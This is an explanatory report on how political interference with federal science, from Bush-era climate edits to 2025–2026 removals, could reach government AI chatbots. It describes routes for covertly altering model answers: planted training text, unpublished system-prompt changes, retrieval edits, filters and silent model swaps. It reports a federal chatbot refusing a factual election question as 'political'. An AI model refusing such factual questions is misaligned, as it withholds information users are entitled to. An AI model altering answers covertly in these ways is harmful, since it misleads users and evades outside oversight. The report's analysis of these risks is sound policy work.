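# Protecting the factual accuracy of AI models from political interference: what scientific integrity rules can teach

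## What is political interference with a factual finding, and how could it reach an AI model?

On September 29, 2026, the Trump administration launched America.gov, a website whose chatbot answers the public's questions from federal sources. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the chatbot had begun refusing questions about the 2020 election as "political" before the launch event was over. By the next day, some users were again getting the answer that Joe Biden had won. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) could not establish from outside whether officials had ordered the changes or the software's answers had simply varied.

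US officials have at times edited, delayed or withheld federal findings on climate, weather and health. Agencies have responded with scientific integrity policies, which are written rules against altering, suppressing or delaying scientific findings for political or other non-scientific reasons. The government now buys, runs and regulates large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on large amounts of text that answer questions in ordinary language. Whether rules written for reports and press releases can protect an LLM's answers depends on what counts as interference and at what stage of producing an answer it could happen.

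### What counts as interference

Political interference is a change to a factual finding, or to its release, that officials make or have others make for reasons other than the evidence. *Protecting the Integrity of Government Science* (2022), a National Science and Technology Council task force's review of federal agency policies, similarly defines interference as "inappropriate, scientifically unjustified intervention in the conduct, management, communication, or use of science". It calls interference political when political officials carry it out "and/or" political considerations motivate it. Either condition is enough, so a career civil servant who softens a sentence to spare the agency trouble with the White House falls within the definition, even if no political appointee (an official chosen by the administration in power) asked for the change.

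The National Science and Technology Council's *A Framework for Federal Scientific Integrity Policy and Practice* (2023) repeats both definitions and adds examples of what it calls inappropriate influence, including holding back a scientific product for any reason other than technical merit or advance notice, reassigning staff to undermine the science, and misrepresenting how uncertain a result is. Nearly all of the examples depend on the lack of a scientific reason. This makes the definition hard to apply, because the motive for an edit, unlike the edit itself, usually leaves no trace in the document.

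The definition is also too narrow for chatbots. The Council defines "science" broadly enough to include economics and statistics, but who won an election is a matter of public record and not obviously a scientific finding. On a plain reading, the policies would protect an official chatbot's answer about global warming but not its answer about the 2020 vote, although one instruction could change both. A definition meant for AI models must also cover facts of public record.

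Much of what officials do with factual material is legitimate, and choosing a policy is the clearest example. Suppose the head of the Environmental Protection Agency reads that burning fossil fuels has caused most recent warming, leaves the scientists' sentence unchanged, and declines to tighten emission limits because of the cost. Critics who think the decision is terrible can still quote the finding against it.

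Correcting an error also changes a finding, so whether a change is interference depends on the reason for it. If a weather office discovers that a rain gauge was faulty and lowers a published storm total, it is responding to new evidence. The 2023 framework allows for this by exempting review for technical merit, and it does not necessarily treat differences of scientific opinion as inappropriate influence. Arguably, even an appointee can dispute a conclusion during review without interfering, as long as the dispute is about the data.

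Agencies may also decide which subjects they speak about, which is harder to distinguish from interference. The Social Security Administration could reasonably offer a chatbot that answers questions about benefits and declines questions about vaccines, which are outside its remit. Declining them doesn't alter any finding about vaccines, and the health agencies still publish theirs. The same refusal would look more like interference if officials had introduced it after seeing an answer they disliked, or had excluded a single awkward fact while allowing closely related questions. Silence can also be a violation, since the 2022 report lists preventing the release of a scientific product without scientific justification. It therefore helps to ask whether the agency set its limits in advance and by subject, and whether the chatbot refers people to someone who does cover the question.

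### Where a model's answers can change

The developer of a model trains it, and the deployer, which may be an agency, configures it and offers it to users. Resellers or software integrators often stand between the two. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget, covers the "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" that agencies must require of the LLMs they buy. It mentions the places where these organisations shape an answer: training, standing instructions, content filters, source citation, comparison between models, and changes by third parties.

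The first route into a model is its training data. A model learns by predicting text across a large collection of documents, many of them from the public web, and it tends to reproduce what those documents state often and consistently. The developer chooses and filters the collection, but anyone who publishes online has some small influence over it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on covert tampering with models, points out that outsiders who plant text this way cannot control whether it survives filtering or has the effect they wanted. Any effect appears only when a new model is trained, typically after months. Banerjee and Aarne consider a broad political slant fairly easy to find by questioning the model repeatedly on sensitive topics. Tracing the slant to particular documents is harder because the collection runs to trillions of words and word fragments, so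 an outsider could notice the slant without knowing what caused it.

The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers, and on comparisons in which people or other models mark the answer they prefer. This later training shapes tone, caution and refusals, and it could teach a model to treat a settled finding as an open question. The developer has almost complete control over it, since most of the material is private and changing it generally takes inside access. Redoing this stage is quicker than training a model from scratch, but the developer still has to train, test and release a new version, which more often takes weeks than hours. The public may notice the new version and some changed answers, but it won't see the instructions the developer gave to the people who marked answers in training. Banerjee and Aarne add that such training can suppress an overt bias while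 subtle patterns persist. Presumably the same is true of accurate answers, so a developer that tried to train away a well-documented fact might find the old answer coming back whenever a user phrased the question differently.

The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, in ordinary language, that the model receives before the user's question. These instructions take precedence over the question. Developers and deployers can each write a system prompt, and *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each added layer further constrains the final response. An agency can therefore add its own instructions without seeing all of the developer's.

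A company can edit a model's system prompt without retraining the model, and Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) observe in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that such an edit changes the model's behaviour at once. They give the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025. On July 9 xAI deleted a line telling the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On July 12 it added a similar line. On July 15 it added an instruction that answers must come from the model's own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Outsiders could follow these changes because xAI keeps a public, dated record of Grok's system prompts. According to Neumann and colleagues, most companies keep theirs confidential, and many also instruct the model not to reveal them.

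Even a published prompt may not be everything the model receives. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) compared five prompts published by the developer Anthropic with leaked versions for the same models, and the leaked texts were several times longer. The leaks are unverified, and most of the extra text concerned tools such as web search, so the gap is poor evidence that anyone was hiding a political instruction.

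Many deployed models also rely on retrieval, in which software searches a chosen collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model to base its answer on. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that America.gov draws on more than 29,000 official sources, and *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's slogan, "29,000 websites into one". The deployer controls which documents are in the collection, the publisher of each page controls its content, and either can make a change within hours. When Weissert and fellow reporters asked about climate change, the chatbot answered that recent warming comes largely from human greenhouse-gas emissions and cited federal climate-science pages. If an agency rewrote those pages, the chatbot's answer would probably change too, even if nobody changed the model or its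 instructions. Where a chatbot cites its sources, an outsider can compare the cited page with an archived copy, but that comparison would not reveal a document that the deployer had left out of the collection.

Output filters are separate software that checks a model's draft answer and blocks or replaces anything that breaks a rule. Similar filters can check the question before it reaches the model. Developers, deployers and the firms between them can each add filters, and a new rule can take effect in minutes. The user sees a refusal but not its source, which might be a filter, a line in the system prompt, or caution the model learned in training. Experts Lotz consulted also offered innocent explanations for inconsistent refusals, including that a question that is borderline "too political" may be refused or answered by chance, and that a site may be reusing stored answers.

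Finally, the deployer chooses the model. Two models with different training may treat the same question differently, and America.gov uses both Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. A deployer can switch models within a day if its software already connects to both, but adding a new supplier may take a contract and several months. Users may never learn which model wrote their answer. Banerjee and Aarne recommend guarding against covert replacement with checksums, a kind of digital fingerprint of the model's files, but these help only people who can check the files.

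So the deployer, which may be a government agency, has the fastest ways to change an answer, and most of them leave no public record unless the deployer chooses to publish one. Interference is also usually harder to detect in a model's answers than in agency science. A doctored report has an earlier draft, and usually an author who remembers writing it. But a model writes each answer anew, and its wording can differ between users even when nobody has changed anything, so there is often no original to compare with the altered version and no scientist to object.

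### The government's four roles

As a buyer, the government sets conditions on what developers and resellers supply. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to make the relevant requirements material to payment, so that an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A buyer can influence a system prompt without writing any of it, and a vendor may find it cheaper to change a model for all its customers than to maintain a separate federal version. Under the memorandum, agencies that want fuller disclosure may ask vendors about changes made to comply with other governments' regulations, but the suggested questions include none about changes that a US official requested.

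When the government is the deployer, as with America.gov or an agency's internal assistant for its staff, it directly controls the system prompt, the retrieval collection, the filters and the choice of model. An agency that trains its own model is also the developer. The memorandum directs agencies to consider whether its requirements should apply to such models, but does not apply them automatically.

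A regulator has less direct influence because it has no access to anyone's system prompt. Federal bodies write and enforce rules for AI that private companies offer to private users, and the memorandum expressly excludes those activities. A developer that faces an investigation or hopes for a favourable rule may change its model without receiving an order, and there may then be no document to find.

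The oldest of these roles is publisher. Models learn from and retrieve federal pages on climate, weather and health. Taking a page down affects a retrieval system as soon as its collection updates. But a model that has already learned from the page keeps some of what it learned, and later models may still learn from archived copies. Information deleted today to keep it from the public could therefore take years to disappear from models, and might never disappear completely.

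The government can hold several of these roles at once. With America.gov it obtains models from outside, configures the service and publishes the sources, so officials who wanted a different answer could get one in several ways. A safeguard that covered only the system prompt would miss an edit to the underlying pages. Scientific integrity policies can miss a change to the system prompt, because they were developed for findings that agencies produce and communicate themselves.

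The 2022 report of the National Science and Technology Council lists types of scientific integrity violations, including altering documents, suppressing or delaying them, and exaggerating uncertainty. It separately mentions keeping scientists from the media. Each has a rough counterpart in a model. Exaggerated uncertainty needs the most care, because a hedged answer is accurate when the evidence is mixed. The interference is in expressing more doubt than the evidence supports.

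| Interference in agency science | Counterpart in a model | What a user might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting: an official changes the wording of a conclusion | An instruction or later training makes the model give a conclusion the evidence does not support | A fluent answer with no sign of the change |
| Deletion: an official cuts a passage or takes down a page | The deployer removes documents from the retrieval collection, or the developer drops them from the training data | A thinner answer, or one that cites other sources |
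| Delay: an official holds a finished report back | The deployer keeps a new finding out of the collection | Out-of-date figures |
| Gagging: an official bars scientists from speaking to the press | A filter or instruction makes the model refuse a factual question | A refusal, without its real reason |
| Added doubt: an official exaggerates the uncertainty | An instruction makes the model present a settled finding as disputed | An answer that looks balanced |

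## How have political officials edited federal climate science?

Philip Cooney's work at the White House is probably the best-documented case of an official exaggerating scientific uncertainty. In 2001 he joined the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which helps the president devise and promote environmental policy, and he became its chief of staff. He was a lawyer with no scientific training who had spent more than 15 years at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, most recently as leader of its climate team.

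The public learned of Cooney's edits through Rick Piltz, a senior associate in the office that coordinated climate research across federal agencies. Piltz resigned in March 2005, and the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that gives whistleblowers legal help, passed marked-up drafts to the *New York Times*. Revkin (2005), in *Bush Aide Softened Greenhouse Gas Links to Global Warming*, reported that Cooney had edited by hand descriptions of research that government scientists and their supervisors had already approved. Cooney left the administration two days after the story appeared, and ExxonMobil hired him, according to the American Institute of Physics.

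Congress then obtained about 27,000 pages of documents from CEQ. The House Oversight Committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science under the Bush Administration* (2007) counts at least 294 edits that Cooney and a colleague, Bryan Hannegan, made to drafts of the government's strategic plan for climate research. Of these, 181 added or stressed uncertainty and 113 played down the human role in warming. The committee says only that "dozens" of each kind reached the plan published in July 2003.

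Most of the edits were small. Where the scientists had written "Warming temperatures will also affect Arctic land areas", Cooney changed "will" to "may", which turned a prediction into a possibility. The scientists had also written that recent warming "has been linked" to coral bleaching, among other things. They hadn't claimed that warming was the cause, but Cooney still weakened the wording to "has been indicated as potentially linked".

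A third edit concerned computer simulations of the past century. The draft stated that they "have demonstrated" that the observed changes "are consistent with a significant contribution from human activity". Cooney replaced "demonstrated" with "indicated" and put "likely" before "consistent". Calling a result consistent with a cause is already cautious, since it means only that the two don't conflict, so "likely" seems to add only an impression of doubt.

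Hardly any of these changes made a sentence false. Piltz told the committee that together they shifted the tone of a draft that was already quite cautious. For much the same reason, it is hard to judge whether an AI model's hedged answer is accurate.

Cooney went further with the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2003 *Report on the Environment*, which the agency meant as its first national picture of environmental conditions. The draft quoted the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences: "Greenhouse gases are accumulating in the atmosphere as a result of human activities". Cooney replaced the quotation with a passage that mentioned only "some activities" that emit gases and "may affect" the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation. He also added a reference to a paper, funded by the American Petroleum Institute, that disputed that the twentieth century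 was the warmest of the past thousand years.

EPA staff set out three options for the agency's head, Christine Todd Whitman. She could accept the edits, but the agency would face severe criticism for "poorly representing the science". She could drop the climate section. Or she could keep negotiating, which staff saw as the only way to get a credible section, though they thought it would probably fail and might antagonise the White House. Whitman dropped the section. The year before, the agency had also left climate change out of its annual air quality report after Cooney questioned why it was included. The House committee calls that a veto, although Cooney wrote in an email the next day that the EPA had agreed.

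### Was this normal interagency review?

White House officials told Revkin that Cooney's changes were part of the normal review for all such documents, and pointed out that the National Academy of Sciences had endorsed the research plan. The Academy's panel largely endorsed the plan but, as Revkin noted, also warned that the administration's procedures for vetting climate reports could lead to excessive political interference.

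Republicans on the House Oversight Committee gave a more detailed defence in their *Preliminary Minority Views on Draft Committee Report* (2007). They argued that CEQ was one of many reviewers, with nearly thirty agencies taking part, and that James Mahoney, the meteorologist who directed the climate program, had final authority over the research plan. They added that Cooney relied on a 2001 National Research Council report, that Hannegan was a climate scientist, and that nobody had asked independent scientists to assess the edits one by one.

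The minority is partly right. The review was an ordinary procedure, and the council's 2001 report did contain caveats, including that natural variability could not be ruled out as the explanation for a significant part of the warming. The minority also defends "may" in the Arctic sentence because no future effect is certain, and a careful scientist might have made the same change. The figure of 294 cannot show how one-sided the editing was, because it counts only edits in the two directions the committee was looking for.

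The defence is much weaker on the EPA report, because an editor following the National Research Council had no reason to delete the council's central finding. In a memo to the vice president's office, Cooney acknowledged that both the Academy and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, disagreed with the industry-funded paper. He valued the paper as "an opening to potentially invigorate debate on the actual climate history", which has little to do with whether the paper is correct.

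Mahoney's authority also gave less protection than the minority suggests. In November 2002 he and his colleague Richard Moss wrote to Cooney about *Our Changing Planet*, the climate program's annual report to Congress. They had accepted about 80 percent of roughly 110 proposed revisions but objected to others, including the deletion of a paragraph, which they said would make the summary "less accurate and less balanced". The final version left the paragraph out.

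Cooney had written "These changes must be made" on one set of edits for the EPA. He testified that this was not an order and that he only wanted the agency to respond to comments it had been ignoring. But the White House budget office then told the EPA that "no further changes may be made". The minority is right that Whitman decided to drop the section, but by then the White House had ruled out the version her staff considered credible.

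The committee approved the majority's report on a party-line vote (AIP 2007). The two parties disagreed mainly about what the documents meant and hardly disputed that they were genuine. If political interference means a change made for reasons other than the evidence, the EPA edits fairly clearly qualify. Many of the edits to the research plan are debatable when taken individually.

### Press officers at NASA and NOAA

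Officials can also control what the public hears about a scientist's paper without changing the paper itself. In December 2005, National Public Radio asked to interview James Hansen, the director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, who had just given a widely reported speech on the dangers of warming. George Deutsch, a political appointee in NASA's press office, offered the broadcaster other officials and told Hansen's staff that headquarters did not want Hansen to do the interview. According to a sworn statement by an institute employee, a career press officer left a voicemail threatening "dire consequences" if the interview went ahead.

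Fourteen senators asked NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, to investigate. The inspector general's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) draws on more than 10,000 pages of documents and interviews with 59 witnesses. It concludes that from the fall of 2004 to early 2006 the headquarters press office "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science in its news releases and dealings with the media. The senior press officials said many draft releases were badly written or too technical, but the investigators found the scientists and career press officers more persuasive.

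One of the releases shows how an editor can mislead without writing anything untrue. A NASA scientist had proposed the headline "2005 Ozone Hole Fifth Largest on Record". The press office replaced it, and the first sentence of the published release said the hole was "smaller than in previous years". The investigators accepted that this was technically correct, but the study had found the hole was larger than in 2004, and reporters phoned the scientist to ask why it was shrinking.

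In another draft, on the loss of Arctic sea ice, Deutsch added phrases such as "but this is not certain" after each paragraph containing a scientific statement, according to the scientist who wrote it. Scientists got nearly all of the original text restored, but by then NASA had missed its deadline, and the story appeared as a feature on its website, where journalists were less likely to notice it.

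The inspector general's office also found no evidence that NASA had interfered with the research or its publication in journals. Hansen gave about 20 media interviews between December 2005 and February 2006, eventually including one to National Public Radio. Investigators found no credible evidence that senior NASA or administration officials had directed the press office. That last finding needs some caution, because the White House science office never answered requests for further interviews, and investigators treated its silence as a refusal.

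The evidence of White House involvement is stronger at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the parent agency of the National Weather Service. Kent Laborde, a career press officer there, told the House committee that he sent climate interview requests to CEQ and that an interview would not go ahead if CEQ disapproved. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a television program asked for NOAA scientist Tom Knutson to discuss whether warming was affecting hurricanes. A Commerce Department official checked Knutson's position, learned that it differed somewhat from that of two colleagues who blamed natural cycles, and wrote, "why can't we have one of the other guys on then?" The Republican minority replied that the committee had relied on a single witness for its account of approvals, and that Mahoney, not the White House, seemed to have started the practice. But the email about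 Knutson doesn't depend on Laborde's memory, and it shows an official choosing a scientist based on what he would say.

### Testimony to Congress

White House offices also review what agency scientists tell Congress. In July 2006 Thomas Karl, director of NOAA's National Climatic Data Center, prepared testimony stating that human influences "dominated" modern climate change. A reviewer at the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) changed the word to "affected". The budget office deleted a sentence that put the probability that humans were largely responsible for many recent changes at more than 95 percent, and asked whether this was Karl's "personal opinion" or the "Admin's position". The estimate was a scientific judgement, so the administration's position on it should not have mattered. NOAA resisted some changes. The CEQ reviewer wanted to say that recent warming was "influenced by" greenhouse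 gases, but NOAA kept its statement that they mostly explained it.

The cuts were much larger the following year, when Julie Gerberding, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), testified to the Senate about climate change and health. AIP's *Controversy Surrounding Climate Change Testimony* (2007) records that the budget office cut her draft from twelve pages to six. Gerberding still told senators that climate change would have a broad range of effects on health, but the passages describing nine of them were gone. She said she was "absolutely happy" with the result, while scientists at her agency complained that the White House had "gutted" it.

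A White House spokeswoman said that parts of the draft did not match the latest IPCC report. John Marburger, the president's science adviser, said that his reviewers had offered comments and questions to make the text more accurate and had not sought to remove sections. If the draft did misstate the IPCC's findings, an editor could have corrected those sentences. California Healthline's *Climate Change Poses Public Health Threat, CDC Chief Testifies* quotes one of the deleted lines, which said that the "CDC considers climate change a serious public concern". This line described the agency's own view, so a mismatch with the IPCC could hardly explain its removal.

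Jason Burnett, the EPA's former senior adviser on climate change, gave senators a different explanation in July 2008. In a letter reported by CBS News, he wrote that CEQ and Vice President Dick Cheney's office had wanted to delete "any discussions of the human health consequences of climate change". Cheney's spokeswoman declined to discuss internal deliberations. Burnett was not a neutral witness, since he had given $4,600 to Barack Obama's presidential campaign (Los Angeles Times, 2008), but his account fits the pattern of the cuts better than Marburger's.

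### How common was it?

Individual cases cannot show how often interference happened. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that campaigns against political interference in science, tried to find out by mailing a questionnaire to more than 1,600 climate scientists at seven federal agencies. *Atmosphere of Pressure* (Donaghy, Freeman and colleagues, 2007) reports that 279 replied. The response rate was about 19 percent, counting a smaller group surveyed outside the federal government.

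| What federal respondents reported | Share of those answering |
|---|---|
| Pressure to remove terms such as "climate change" or "global warming" | 46% |
| Edits during review that changed the meaning of findings | 43% |
| Disappearance or unusual delay of websites, reports or similar material | 38% |
| Officials' statements that misrepresented findings | 37% |
| At least one personal experience of interference in the past five years | 58% |

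The first four rows combine what scientists "perceived" with what happened to them, so several people may have been describing the same incident secondhand. The last row is more reliable, and represents 150 scientists who together reported at least 435 incidents. Among respondents whose work frequently or always touched on sensitive issues, 78 percent had personally experienced interference.

Scientists chose whether to reply, and those with a grievance had more reason to. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atmosphere of Pressure* question-and-answer sheet says the results are "not intended to be representative" of all the scientists contacted. The replies were also anonymous, which protected respondents but left outsiders unable to check the incidents. The survey therefore does not show that 58 percent of all federal climate scientists had experienced interference. It is easier to defend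 a minimum of roughly 9 percent of the scientists contacted, which counts the 150 who reported interference and assumes that nobody who ignored the questionnaire had anything to report.

Donaghy and colleagues also surveyed the National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose scientists are not federal employees, and found that 22 percent of respondents had experienced interference. That rate is lower than the one for federal scientists, as one would expect, but only 29 people at the center replied, so it represents about six people.

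NASA's inspector general cited an audit that seems to contradict the survey. None of 287 authors at four NASA centers had experienced suppression of their research or knew of anyone who had. However, the audit concerned the release of scientific and technical papers, while the survey also asked about websites, official statements and other communications. Both results could be accurate if officials mostly left research alone and interfered with how the public heard about it. The survey responses suggest this, since 88 percent of respondents thought the quality of federal climate science was still strong.

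### Removals and replacements in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has relied more on removing the people and websites that publish climate findings than on editing drafts. In 2025 it dismissed the scientists behind the National Climate Assessment, the periodic report on how warming affects the United States. Some of them have continued the work outside government, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' notice *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026). Dismissing authors before they finish leaves no official text to compare with an earlier version, so a count like the House committee's would be impossible.

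In June 2025 NOAA closed climate.gov, which had explained climate science to the public for 15 years, and redirected visitors to its main website. A banner said this was to comply with "Restoring Gold Standard Science", President Trump's May 2025 executive order calling for transparent, reproducible and peer-reviewed research. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, object that the administration never said which part of the order the website had violated. They work for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, which monitors federal websites and has counted more than 1,000 cases of what it calls information suppression since the administration took office. Those cases cover public health, clean energy and environmental justice as well as climate.

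The EPA gave a similar reason in February 2026 when it dissolved its main research arm, the Office of Research and Development. A spokesperson called this a "science-centered decision". The replacement has about 1,200 fewer employees and sits within the office of the agency's politically appointed head. Gehrke and Pacenza quote an agency memo stating that research projects "must be supported by appropriate political leadership". Deciding what to study is ordinarily a policy choice and doesn't change any findings, but an appointee who can refuse a project may be able to prevent unwelcome findings without editing any results.

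The administration has also moved to change the National Climate Assessment. Waldman (2026), in *The administration has a new climate change office*, reported in July that the administration had re-established the office responsible for the assessment, after gutting it in 2025, and put a critic of climate science in charge. On August 25, the federal program that produces the assessment proposed amending the latest edition, from 2023. Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, argue that the change would weaken the assessment's role in federal policy and planning.

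The administration says it wants to reframe how the assessment treats its worst-case scenarios because United Nations scientists said earlier in 2026 that one of them was not plausible, according to SEJ's *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report* (2026). Revising a projection when its assumptions no longer hold is normal scientific practice, and a better-supported reason than Cooney had for most of his edits. But that reason would justify changing only the findings that depend on the discarded scenario, not the measurements of warming so far or the explanation of its cause.

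Experts quoted in Climate.us' *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026) doubt that the amendment is necessary or objective, and question whether it follows the strict procedures that apply to the government's most influential scientific assessments. They could raise those objections while the amendment was still a proposal, whereas Cooney's edits to the research plan became public almost two years after the government published it.

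## What do scientific integrity policies require, and who enforces them?

Federal scientific integrity policies grew out of disputes over climate science under President George W. Bush. On March 9, 2009, President Barack Obama signed a *Memorandum on Scientific Integrity*. Its central sentence reads, "Political officials should not suppress or alter scientific or technological findings and conclusions."

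Obama added six principles. Among other things, agencies should hire scientists for their knowledge and integrity, publish the findings behind their policy decisions, have procedures for cases in which someone may have compromised the science, and protect whistleblowers. He gave John Holdren, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), 120 days to recommend how to put the principles into practice. Under its terms, the memorandum created no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

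Holdren took about 21 months to issue his guidance, which is dated December 17, 2010. *The New Scientific Integrity Guidelines*, a 2011 commentary, criticized the delay and described Obama's memorandum as "long on hortatory language, and short on detail". In the White House's *Scientific Integrity* (2010), Holdren presented the guidance as a set of minimum standards that included "a clear prohibition on political interference in scientific processes".

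Several provisions seem to respond to cases from the Bush years. According to a summary by the National Science and Technology Council, scientists may speak to the media about their official work if they coordinate with their supervisor and the press office, and agencies need a way to settle disputes over interviews. Agencies must also describe the uncertainties and probabilities in projections. AIP's *OSTP Director Issues Memorandum on Scientific Integrity* (2011) quotes a promise that the White House budget office would set standards for its own staff to follow when reviewing scientific testimony to Congress. That office had cut Julie Gerberding's testimony on climate and health.

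Holdren gave the strongest protection to federal advisory committees. A committee's reports count as its own findings, so neither the agency nor any other part of the government may revise them. He did not exempt reports by agency staff, and the climate research plan that Philip Cooney edited was a staff report.

Paul Broun, the Republican who chaired the House science committee's investigations panel, said the guidelines "seem very similar to the standing guidance already in place" and asked how agencies would carry them out. Holdren had let each agency choose its own methods. The Department of the Interior issued the first policy under the guidelines in January 2011. Holdren later reported in the White House's *Scientific Integrity Policies Increasingly in Place* that 20 federal bodies had sent him draft or final policies.

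President Biden's January 2021 memorandum, *Restoring Trust in Government Through Scientific Integrity and Evidence-Based Policymaking*, went further. It required policies that "ban improper political interference" in research and prevent anyone from suppressing or distorting findings. The policies had to cover contractors who do scientific work and all employees "regardless of the nature of their appointment", which includes political appointees. Every agency, even one that does no research, had to name a senior career employee as its scientific integrity official. Agencies also had to publish their procedures for complaints and appeals, and report each year how many investigations they had carried out.

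Biden also ordered a review of the existing policies. A task force of 57 people from 29 agencies published the results in January 2022. It found that more than 20 agencies had policies, including all the major science agencies, and that most of these at least partly covered the four areas in Holdren's guidance. But the policies varied widely. For example, some gave scientists a right to check what the agency published about their work, while others didn't mention it. The National Science and Technology Council's 2023 framework tried to reduce these differences by giving agencies a common definition of scientific integrity and a model policy to adapt (OSTP, 2023).

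### What a strong policy contains

The 2022 report includes a long list of good practices, many already in use at one or more agencies. The task force did not have time to evaluate how well each one worked, so the list is informed opinion about what a strong policy should contain.

The first element is a ban on altering or suppressing findings. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, used to have a policy to "prohibit political interference or inappropriate influence on scientific activities". A ban that covered only scientists would not have applied to the NASA press officers who rewrote the news releases. The Interior Department's code of conduct covers everyone from volunteers to the department's leaders, with separate expectations for people who do science and people who make decisions. The task force acknowledged that the line between a legitimate edit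 and interference is "often not clear without deeper analysis".

A right of last review lets scientists check the scientific content of a news release based mainly on their research, even if they may not comment on policy. A NASA scientist whose ozone headline was replaced by the press office could have used that right to object before reporters started calling. But the right to review a text doesn't let scientists refuse changes to it. James Mahoney and Richard Moss saw the White House's edits to the climate program's annual report and objected in writing, yet a paragraph was still cut.

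Before a federal scientist can publish a paper, the agency usually has to approve it, a step known as clearance. Clearance needs a deadline because an official can suppress a paper without rejecting it by never finishing the review. The task force wanted to prevent unjustified delays inside agencies, though it noted that agencies can't control how long outside peer review takes. It also suggested letting scientists post a manuscript online once the agency has cleared it, without waiting for a journal. The US Geological Survey removed the names of senior political leaders from the inside covers of its publications to avoid any appearance that those leaders had influenced the science.

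The media rules are weaker than they appear because agencies choose their own spokespersons. Holdren's guidance lets scientists talk to reporters, but it also tells agencies to offer "articulate and knowledgeable spokespersons". The Commerce Department official who wanted "one of the other guys" in place of the hurricane researcher Tom Knutson could probably have complied with that rule, since the other scientists were knowledgeable too. The guidance's process for settling interview disputes would have helped only if Knutson had learned why someone else got the interview.

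Some policies also have a procedure for scientific dissent. Biden's memorandum required a published process for resolving disagreements about methods and conclusions. This can help separate honest disagreement from interference, because each side has to give its scientific reasons. Cooney could have used such a procedure to argue for the industry-funded paper on past temperatures, but he would have had to defend the paper's accuracy rather than its value in reviving a debate.

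An agency's internal rules do not automatically bind its contractors, so contractors need to be covered separately. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule that puts a scientific integrity clause in contracts that might require a company to perform, communicate or supervise scientific work. The clause also applies to firms that use scientific information to provide advisory services. It might well cover a company that supplied a chatbot to answer questions about pollution, so it is a useful precedent for AI contracts.

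### How a complaint moves from filing to finding

A complaint normally goes to the agency's scientific integrity official. Many scientists ask this official for informal advice first, sometimes to find out whether the policy covers their problem. The EPA has averaged more than 10 such requests a year, and in some years it received 60 to 90.

Suppose an agency hydrologist files a formal complaint that a manager deleted the main conclusion of a flood study. Terms vary between agencies, but the National Science and Technology Council describes a typical sequence:

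1. **Screening.** The integrity official checks that the policy covers the allegation and that it is credible and specific enough to investigate.
2. **Fact-finding.** The official collects the drafts and emails and interviews the hydrologist, the manager and any witnesses.
3. **Review of the evidence.** The official, or a panel of experts in a difficult case, works out whether the deletion had a scientific reason and how far it distorted the study.
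4. **Determination.** The official or panel decides whether the manager violated the policy, using a set standard of proof.
5. **Recommendations.** These might include restoring the conclusion and changing the review procedure so that the same thing doesn't happen again.
6. **Appeal.** The manager can challenge the finding in writing, for example with new evidence. The task force suggested that the person who complained should also be able to appeal if the official dismisses the case at screening.

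The integrity official can recommend correcting the study, but management and the human resources department decide whether to discipline the manager. The task force wanted integrity officials to have clear authority to compel cooperation and enforce scientific corrections, which suggests that many lacked it. It also found that many agencies had only one integrity official, who often had other duties.

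Fear of retaliation keeps some scientists from complaining. Complaining anonymously protects them most, but investigators then can't ask them follow-up questions. Although federal law protects whistleblowers, the task force warned that this protection may not cover every kind of integrity violation.

The task force called violations by high-level officials "the most problematic and difficult to address", because those officials often supervise the people who would investigate them. The integrity official reports to a chief science officer, who may be a political appointee, and senior leaders control most penalties. NOAA faced this problem after political officials contradicted its forecasters during Hurricane Dorian in 2019.

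The 2020 census is another example. The Census Bureau wanted more time for the count because of the COVID-19 pandemic, but in August 2020 it announced a shorter schedule. The Commerce Department's inspector general found that the bureau had not made that decision, and concluded that the shorter schedule made an incomplete or inaccurate count more likely. When the task force published its report in January 2022, nobody had faced consequences.

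The task force proposed a council of integrity officials from across the government, which could take over cases that an agency could not credibly handle itself. The council would have moved the decision out of the accused official's agency but kept it within the executive branch, so it would have offered less protection against interference from the White House.

### Restoring Gold Standard Science

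President Trump replaced much of this system on May 23, 2025, with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). The order begins with failures it attributes to scientists and the previous administration, including falsified data, research that other scientists cannot reproduce, and guidance on reopening schools that incorporated edits from a teachers' union. It also cites a federal assessment of the North Atlantic right whale, which an appeals court overturned because the agency had deliberately looked for the worst case. The whale case is a reminder that career staff can also skew evidence. Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, welcomed the order as "a sea-change in national policy", according to CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*.

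The order defines gold standard science with nine tenets. Science must be:

- reproducible
- transparent
- communicative of error and uncertainty
- collaborative and interdisciplinary
- skeptical of its own findings and assumptions
- structured so that evidence could prove a hypothesis false
- subject to unbiased peer review
- accepting of negative results as positive outcomes
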